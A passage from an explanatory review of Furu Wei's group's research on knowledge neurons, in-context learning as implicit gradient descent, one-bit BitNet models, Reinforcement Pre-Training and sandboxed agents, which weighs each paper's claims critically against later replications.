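The damage was well targeted, but BERT was already very poor at birthplaces, with an initial perplexity of 1,450, so there was little to erase. On citizenship, where BERT was much better, perplexity rose by only 37%. Dai and colleagues presented the edits as a proof of concept and left precise editing to later work.

### Do the neurons hold facts or word patterns?

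Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accepted that the method finds influential neurons but disputed calling them knowledge neurons. They applied it to grammatical agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. It found one neuron in BERT for the singular and another for the plural, which turned up for every pair with "these" or "those". By the same measures, grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and in the same top layers.

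This alone doesn't refute the 2021 paper, which said that its method would also work for other kinds of knowledge. The result was more damaging when Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron. Plural words such as "both" and "several" became less probable, but so did "scattered", which appears more often with plurals but can also go with a singular noun (as in "scattered rioting"). The neuron seemed to reflect which words usually occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

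Switching the neurons off also rarely changed which word BERT ranked higher. It had ranked the grammatical word higher in every sentence of the main test, and it still did so in 94.8% of them. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron editing produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The original paper's figure of 34.4% falls within that range.

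ROME, a later editing method from another team, changes the feed-forward weights directly and succeeds over 96% of the time on the sentence it targets. Niu and colleagues found that its edits were shallow. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In their other main test, they edited the model to make Rome the capital of Canada and expected it to complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", but it gave "Italy". This test is less convincing, because a person who had been misinformed about Canada might well give the same answer.

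Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that knowledge, if a model has it, depends on the whole network. The evidence in the 2021 paper by Dai and colleagues also fits that reading. Among web sentences that named both Dublin and Ireland, those that activated the neurons most called Dublin the capital, while those that activated them least were closer to travel writing. Dai and colleagues took this as a response to the fact itself, but the top sentences also contain the word "capital" and the bottom ones don't. The experiments support the narrower claim that a few neurons measurably affect whether BERT gives a particular answer.

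*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended the search for such neurons to models that handle images as well as text. Its method suppressed the target knowledge more effectively than an earlier method but disturbed other knowledge more. Here again, suppression shows that the neurons have influence but does not establish what they store. Dai and Sui also continued to work on the subject, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists a joint paper from 2025 on activation patterns in language models.

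### In-context learning as hidden training

If a prompt contains several film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by one without a label, a large GPT model can often supply the missing label without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model such a task, does change them. It uses gradient descent, which calculates how the error on each example depends on the weights and adjusts them slightly to reduce it.

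Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that the two processes are closely related. Their argument starts from a known identity. When gradient descent trains a simple layer with weights W, each example xᵢ adds a term eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights, where eᵢ is the correction to the layer's output. For a new input q, the trained layer gives

(W + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ) q = Wq + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢᵀq).

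The sum on the right adds up the corrections from every earlier example, each weighted by that example's similarity to q. Attention does the same, except that it also applies a softmax.

Dai and colleagues ran the identity backwards. In attention, q is compared with each token's key k, and the result weights the token's value v. Let i run over the tokens of the examples and j over the tokens of the question itself. Without the softmax and the scaling factor, the output is

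Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀq) + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (W + ΔW) q,

where W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ and ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ.

Without examples in the prompt, the layer would apply W to q. The examples add ΔW, which has the same form as a gradient-descent update, with vᵢ in place of the correction eᵢ.

The algebra is correct for attention without softmax, but it proves little by itself, so the case rests on the experiments by Dai and colleagues. The algebra holds for any text in the prompt, even nonsense, and for any weights, even random ones. In actual training, a correction comes from an error that training is meant to reduce, but the derivation doesn't require vᵢ to reduce any error. Dai and colleagues also acknowledged that standard attention, which uses softmax, may be more complex.

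The researchers tested two GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks: four on sentiment or subjectivity, one on news topics and one on whether a statement follows from a text. Each model received up to 32 examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. To make the two methods more comparable, the researchers fine-tuned only the weights that produce keys and values, taking one step per example in the same order as the prompt.

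| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also got right | 85.56% | 89.39% | None given |
| Similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
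| Agreement in ranking the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0 for random weights |

The figures in the last three rows are above chance but far from 1, which would mean a perfect match. The first row looks stronger than it is, because in-context learning got most questions right anyway. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly from its prompt, and 91.84% of those that fine-tuning had corrected, so in-context learning was no more likely to get a question right if fine-tuning had corrected it.

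Averaged over the six tasks, the larger model scored 54% with no examples, 67% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. In-context learning's lead over fine-tuning may come partly from the examples, which the team selected to give in-context learning its best result.

The team also tested a change to attention based on the theory. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps into each new one. By analogy, the team added to attention a fading sum of the values of earlier tokens, and trained two models of 350 million weights, one with the addition and one without. The addition raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% and slightly lowered perplexity on ordinary text, from 15.14 to 15.02. These gains are weak evidence for the theory because the addition also gives recent words more influence, which,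 as Dai and colleagues noted, was already known to help language models.

### Tests on untrained and larger models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated these comparisons on the 1.3-billion-weight model and added a control missing from the original, a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows must come from the design of the network or of the measure. For attention outputs, the average similarity over five tasks was about 0.09 in both the trained and untrained models.

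Deutch and colleagues also found a fault in that measure. The original team had rescaled each output vector to length one before subtracting the starting vector, so the starting vector no longer cancels out, and the remainder makes unrelated changes look alike. In a worked example, two large random changes scored 0.25, more than either GPT model had averaged. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102. This is the most serious objection to the 2022 paper because it uses the paper's own test.

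Some similarity remained on a corrected measure of attention weights, where the trained model averaged 0.22 over the five tasks and the untrained one 0.15. Deutch and colleagues also pointed out a fixable mismatch. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the layers above it, but when a model processes a prompt, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. When they trained each layer using only the information available at that point, similarity rose on both corrected measures, to 0.167 for outputs and 0.336 for attention weights. They suggested that a weaker version of the theory might hold.

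Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, instead compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. In-context learning depends, often heavily, on the order of the examples in the prompt, while standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. This argument does not apply to the 2022 experiments, which trained on one example at a time. But Shen and colleagues also tested methods that depend on order, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to it.

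They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and compared its ten most probable next words with those it gave when the examples were in the prompt instead. The two lists overlapped less than lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. With eight examples it reached 42% on news topics, and with 512 it reached 69%, roughly what in-context learning achieved with a few.

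Shen and colleagues did not closely replicate the earlier experiment. They trained for up to 200 passes over the examples and changed either the whole model or the value weights of a single layer, while Dai and colleagues had taken one small step per example. They also tested a very broad claim, that the two processes are equivalent for any pre-trained Transformer and any well-defined task, and conceded that it may be too strong. They concluded that equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Together with the untrained-model result, this leaves little support for the idea that ordinary language models fine-tune themselves as they process a prompt.

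The evidence is stronger for a narrower idea, that Transformers can carry out gradient descent on a small problem, such as fitting a line to points. Several teams have shown this by training Transformers on such problems or setting their weights by hand. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) continued this work by arguing that Transformers may learn to classify examples through kernel gradient descent, a variant that relies on a measure of similarity between inputs. These results show what the architecture can do, but a model trained on ordinary text may work differently.

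In the main rival account, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which of its pre-training tasks to perform. If the examples mostly identify a task, that would explain why a few of them can achieve more in a prompt than in fine-tuning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites both this account and the 2022 paper.

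## One-bit models, reinforcement pre-training and Wei's views on scaling

From about 2023, Wei's group focused more on changing the design and training of large models. UniLM and its relatives had mostly kept the standard Transformer and varied what it learned from. Among the newer designs, RetNet replaces attention with a mechanism that needs a fixed amount of memory regardless of text length. YOCO uses a sixth of a Transformer's memory, according to Microsoft Research Asia's magazine, *Matrix* (2024). *Matrix* (2025) presented the Differential Transformer as a way to reduce noise in learning.

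The best-known result of this shift is BitNet, a family of language models with weights of about one bit each. Shuming Ma of Microsoft Research, who also worked on RetNet, is one of Wei's main collaborators on BitNet. Ma was the second author of *BitNet* (2023), which introduced the design. Ma and Hongyu Wang of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences share equal credit for the two main papers that followed, and Wei is the last and corresponding author of both.

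### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

Most language models store each weight in 16 bits. Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits, but coarser rounding usually makes the model worse. Wei's group instead trained models with very coarse weights from the start, so that the network could adapt to them. The first BitNet allowed only weights of −1 and 1. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 0 and called the result BitNet b1.58.

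The rounding rule for a weight w is

w̃ = clip(round(w / γ), −1, 1),

where γ is the mean absolute value of all the weights in the same matrix. Suppose a matrix has just four weights: 0.8, −0.1, −0.6 and 0.3. Their mean absolute value is 0.45. Dividing by it gives 1.78, −0.22, −1.33 and 0.67, which round to 2, 0, −1 and 1. Clipping then reduces the 2 to 1, so the weights become 1, 0, −1 and 1. Any weight smaller than half of γ in absolute value turns into 0.

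The number in the name is roughly how many bits each weight needs. A set of n weights with three possible values each has 3ⁿ combinations, and telling these apart takes log₂(3ⁿ) = n log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58 bits per weight. "One-bit" is therefore a loose label for the later models.

With these weights, a layer hardly needs to multiply. For the inputs 50, 20, 30 and 10, the original weights give 0.8 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 23. With the rounded weights, the layer adds 50, skips 20, subtracts 30 and adds 10, which makes 30. It then multiplies once by γ to restore the scale, which gives 13.5. The gap between 23 and 13.5 shows why rounding a model this coarsely after training does so much damage.

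BitNet b1.58 also rounds the inputs to 8-bit integers, so the additions use little energy. By the group's energy figures, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 0.50 picojoules, while an 8-bit addition uses 0.007. The ratio of the two is the 71.4-fold energy saving that the paper claims for the arithmetic of matrix multiplication.

Training still needs the precise weights, because most of gradient descent's small adjustments would vanish if the computer rounded the weights permanently after each step. The program therefore keeps a full-precision copy, uses a rounded version of it for each pass through the network and applies the adjustments to the full-precision copy. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would leave gradient descent with no usable gradient. *BitNet Text Embeddings* (2026), which applies the same rounding to an already trained model, describes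 the usual workaround, the straight-through estimator. It calculates the adjustments as if the rounding step were absent. The savings therefore come when people run the model, and training gets little benefit.

### From small tests to an open model

Ma and colleagues compared BitNet b1.58 with their own 16-bit version of Meta's LLaMA design, training both on the same 100 billion tokens of text. Accuracy is the average over seven language tests, and lower perplexity is better.

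| Weights | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, BitNet | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, BitNet | Memory, 16-bit | Memory, BitNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 45.5% | 44.3% | 2.08 GB | 0.80 GB |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 46.2% | 45.4% | 3.34 GB | 1.14 GB |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 7.89 GB | 2.22 GB |

BitNet caught up with ordinary models as the models grew. Its lead at 3 billion weights is so small that it is safer to call them about equal. *TernaryLM* (2026) also found a disadvantage at small scale. Its three-valued model had a perplexity of 58.42 on held-out text, against 28.25 for an ordinary model of the same design. The paper counts as a benefit that the three-valued model did almost as well on held-out text as on its training text, but the ordinary model still predicted the held-out text far better.

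BitNet cut memory use by a factor of 3.6 at 3 billion weights, well short of the factor of ten that going from 16 bits per weight to 1.58 would suggest. One reason is that the embeddings stay in full precision, despite the abstract's statement that "every single parameter" has one of three values. Embeddings take up a smaller share of a larger model, so the savings grow with size. At 70 billion weights, BitNet ran 4.1 times as fast as the 16-bit design. But the group measured only efficiency at that size and did not test quality above 3.9 billion weights.

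In April 2025 the group released a model for others to use. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, describe a model with 2 billion weights and 4 trillion training tokens, forty times as many as in the main 2024 comparison. The text came from public web pages and code, with some machine-generated mathematics. The team then fine-tuned the model on sample conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. It compared the result with five small open models, all in full precision:

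| Model | Training tokens | Memory without embeddings | Time per token on a laptop | Estimated energy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 4 trillion | 0.4 GB | 29 ms | 0.028 J | 54.19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 2.6 GB | 65 ms | 0.347 J | 55.23 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 3.2 GB | 67 ms | 0.425 J | 48.70 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 2.0 GB | 48 ms | 0.258 J | 44.90 |
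| Gemma-3 1B | 2 trillion | 1.4 GB | 41 ms | 0.186 J | 43.74 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 GB | 124 ms | 0.649 J | 42.05 |

BitNet came first on four of the sixteen tests. Against Qwen2.5, the strongest rival, it did slightly better on school mathematics (58.38 to 56.79) but clearly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53.17 to 60.25), and on writing code (38.40 to 50.60). Qwen2.5 was trained on over four times as much text, which may explain part of its lead on those two tests, but it also had fewer weights.

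The efficiency figures slightly overstate BitNet's advantage. The energy column is calculated from the arithmetic of matrix multiplication alone. The laptop ran BitNet with the group's own software, bitnet.cpp, and the other models with a different program. The memory column leaves out the embeddings for the model's 128,256 tokens, which are a sizeable part of any model this small. Even so, a six-fold difference in memory from Qwen2.5 is too large to result from these choices alone.

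An ordinary model rounded to 4 bits is the practical alternative to BitNet for someone who wants a small model on a laptop. Ma and colleagues tested two such versions of Qwen2.5, each taking up 0.7 GB. They averaged 52.15 and 51.17 on three tests, compared with 55.01 for BitNet. These averages are weaker evidence for BitNet than they seem, because it also beat the uncompressed Qwen2.5 on two of the three tests. On the third, MMLU, both 4-bit versions still led BitNet by more than four points.

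The case for training with coarse weights from the start is stronger. BitNet averaged 60.68 over eleven tests. Other developers had converted two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to 1.58 bits after training, and these averaged 50.76 and 49.75.

### Limits and the work of 2026

The group left models with 7 billion or more weights to future work. It also said the 2025 model was mainly English and needed a longer context. Graphics processors are another obstacle because they have no built-in way to multiply 8-bit inputs by three-valued weights. The group's software stores each weight in 2 bits, packing four into a byte, and unpacks them just before use. Ma and colleagues wrote that current processors are not well designed for such models.

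Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024), in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs*, raised a limit that better chips would not remove. BitNet speeds up the layers that multiply by stored weights. It leaves alone the step in which attention compares tokens with each other, because that step multiplies two sets of freshly computed numbers. Malekar and colleagues adapted Amdahl's law, a rule for partial improvements: if a share f of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

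1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times faster. If the BitNet layers took 80% of the time and ran ten times faster, for example, the model would run only about 3.6 times faster. The share f tends to be larger in big models, so BitNet has most to offer at the sizes where the group had not yet tested its quality.

Work in 2026 made three-valued models smaller and faster. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) at Intel measured 29 of these models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. The 1.58-bit minimum applies only when all three values are equally common. Their format uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and adds a second bit, for the sign, only if it isn't. If z is the share of weights that are zero, the format uses an average of 2 − z bits per weight. That is 1.485 bits for the model with the most zeros, compared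 with 1.625 for the usual format. The new format also made the core calculation up to 1.28 times faster.

*Sparse-BitNet* (2026) allowed at most two nonzero weights in every group of four. This limit raised BitNet's perplexity by 5.7% and a full-precision model's by 18.8%.

Special hardware for these models exists mostly as research designs. *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions* (2026) lists several designs for reprogrammable or custom chips and adds one for a more general processor. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes a program for running such models on ordinary processors. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports that exporting a three-valued model can undo most of the changes that fine-tuning at a low learning rate made to its values.

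Other researchers and developers of open models have taken up the idea. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) credits BitNet b1.58 with popularising three-valued weights, and the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB has trained a 1.58-bit model on Ascend chips. Neither example is evidence that any leading commercial model uses such weights.

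### Rewarding a model for the next token

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), from June 2025, changes the usual training task of predicting the next token, whereas BitNet keeps that task and changes the weights. Qingxiu Dong and Li Dong, listed first on the RPT paper, share equal credit. Zhifang Sui, who worked on the knowledge-neuron study, is a co-author, and Wei is the contact person.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a reward if it succeeds. Developers had used this to teach reasoning, mostly with mathematics problems and other questions whose answers a program can check, but such questions are scarce. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) pointed out that ordinary text supplies a checkable answer at every position, which is the token that comes next.

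Given the words "Electric force grows with charge", for instance, the model writes out its reasoning about how the text might continue, then predicts what comes next. If it predicts "size", as in the original text, it gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. A prediction several tokens long also earns the reward if it matches the text exactly and stops where a token ends. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

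The team started from a 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and used text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems. A smaller model picked out the tokens that were hard to guess, so that training did not waste effort on obvious ones. Accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection was as follows:

| Model and method | Easier tokens | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
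| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT model, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

This main result is three to four points higher than direct prediction and matches that of a model with 32 billion weights. The middle row shows that reasoning did not help until the model was trained to reason on this task.

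When both models reasoned before answering, RPT also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 68.9 to 71.1, and on the graduate-level SuperGPQA from 36.1 to 39.0. Dong and colleagues highlighted the RPT model's lead of some 22 points over the 32-billion-weight model on MMLU-Pro (the actual difference is 14.6), but the larger model had to answer without reasoning. The original 14-billion-weight model already beat it by 12 points when allowed to reason, so the comparison is weak evidence for RPT.

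RPT needs far more computation per training token than ordinary pre-training, which learns from every token of a passage in one pass through the network. RPT makes eight attempts at each prediction, each up to 8,192 tokens long, so the model might generate 65,536 tokens to learn from one. Over 1,000 steps of 256 predictions, it trained on about 256,000 positions, compared with 4 trillion tokens for the 2025 BitNet model.

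"Pre-training" is only an aim for now, because the experiment further trained a model that had already been through ordinary pre-training and reasoning training, and used only mathematical text. Dong and colleagues acknowledged both restrictions and planned to try general text and a model without prior reasoning training. *RLP* (2025), a later method that also rewards reasoning before prediction, works on ordinary web text and gives graded rewards instead of marking each prediction right or wrong. The RPT team had also tried graded rewards and found that they worked about as well as right-or-wrong ones, so the wider choice of text is probably the more important difference.

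### Giving a model a computer

The group extended this use of ordinary text to agents, which are models that act through software. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) introduced LLM-in-Sandbox, which gives a language model a virtual computer for non-programming tasks. Daixuan Cheng of Renmin University of China is the first author, and Wei is the last.

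The model has one tool for running commands, one for editing files and one for ending the task. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. In one task it had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a program that counted characters, checked for shared words and searched through combinations until it had 363 that met the requirements.

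Cheng and colleagues tested seven models in six areas. GPT-5 rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder from 26.0% to 41.5%. Six of the models improved in 32 of 36 comparisons, but GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 in following instructions, so the paper slightly overstates the gains of strong models when it calls them consistent. The computer also gave the models internet access, which they lacked in the ordinary test. The team reworded the questions and checked a sample of the runs to guard against copied answers.

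The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the computer in four of the six areas, dropping from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics. It took nearly twice as many turns as the others but seldom did anything useful with them. Keeping long documents in files cut one model's token use from about 103,000 per question to 13,000, but on chemistry questions DeepSeek's model used six times as many tokens with the computer as without it.

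Training largely fixed the weak model's problem. The team put the background material for general reading tasks in files, often among irrelevant ones, and rewarded correct answers. Qwen3-4B's mathematics score with the computer rose to 53.3%, although the training material did not target mathematics. Training on the same tasks without a computer brought it only to 33.1%. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the improvement came from practice with the computer. For Qwen3-Coder, which could already use the computer, most scores changed little and some fell.

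### Wei on scaling

Wei discussed where the field should go in a 15 January 2026 episode of *AI Next*, a Chinese-language podcast from MSRA. According to Microsoft Research's summary, Wei holds that scaling, the improvement of AI by making models and their training larger, is still the field's first principle but must become "scientific scaling". The episode's title also refers to a "revolution" in how models learn.

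The group's papers suggest what this could mean in practice. The 2024 BitNet paper claims a "new scaling law" because a 13-billion-weight BitNet runs more efficiently than an ordinary model of 3 billion, and the RPT paper calls its method a "new scaling paradigm". Both still pursue scaling but try to get more from it. The link to Wei's phrase is an inference, however, and the summary is in Microsoft's words. The podcast is also an unusual record of anyone's opinions, because AI synthesises the programme and VibeVoice supplies the speech, according to the show's own description, reproduced in Rephonic's directory entry *AI Next*.

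Wei's staff profile at Microsoft Research links to the group's mission, "Advancing AI for Humanity". Neither the profile nor the podcast summary contains a statement by Wei on AI safety, risk or regulation.
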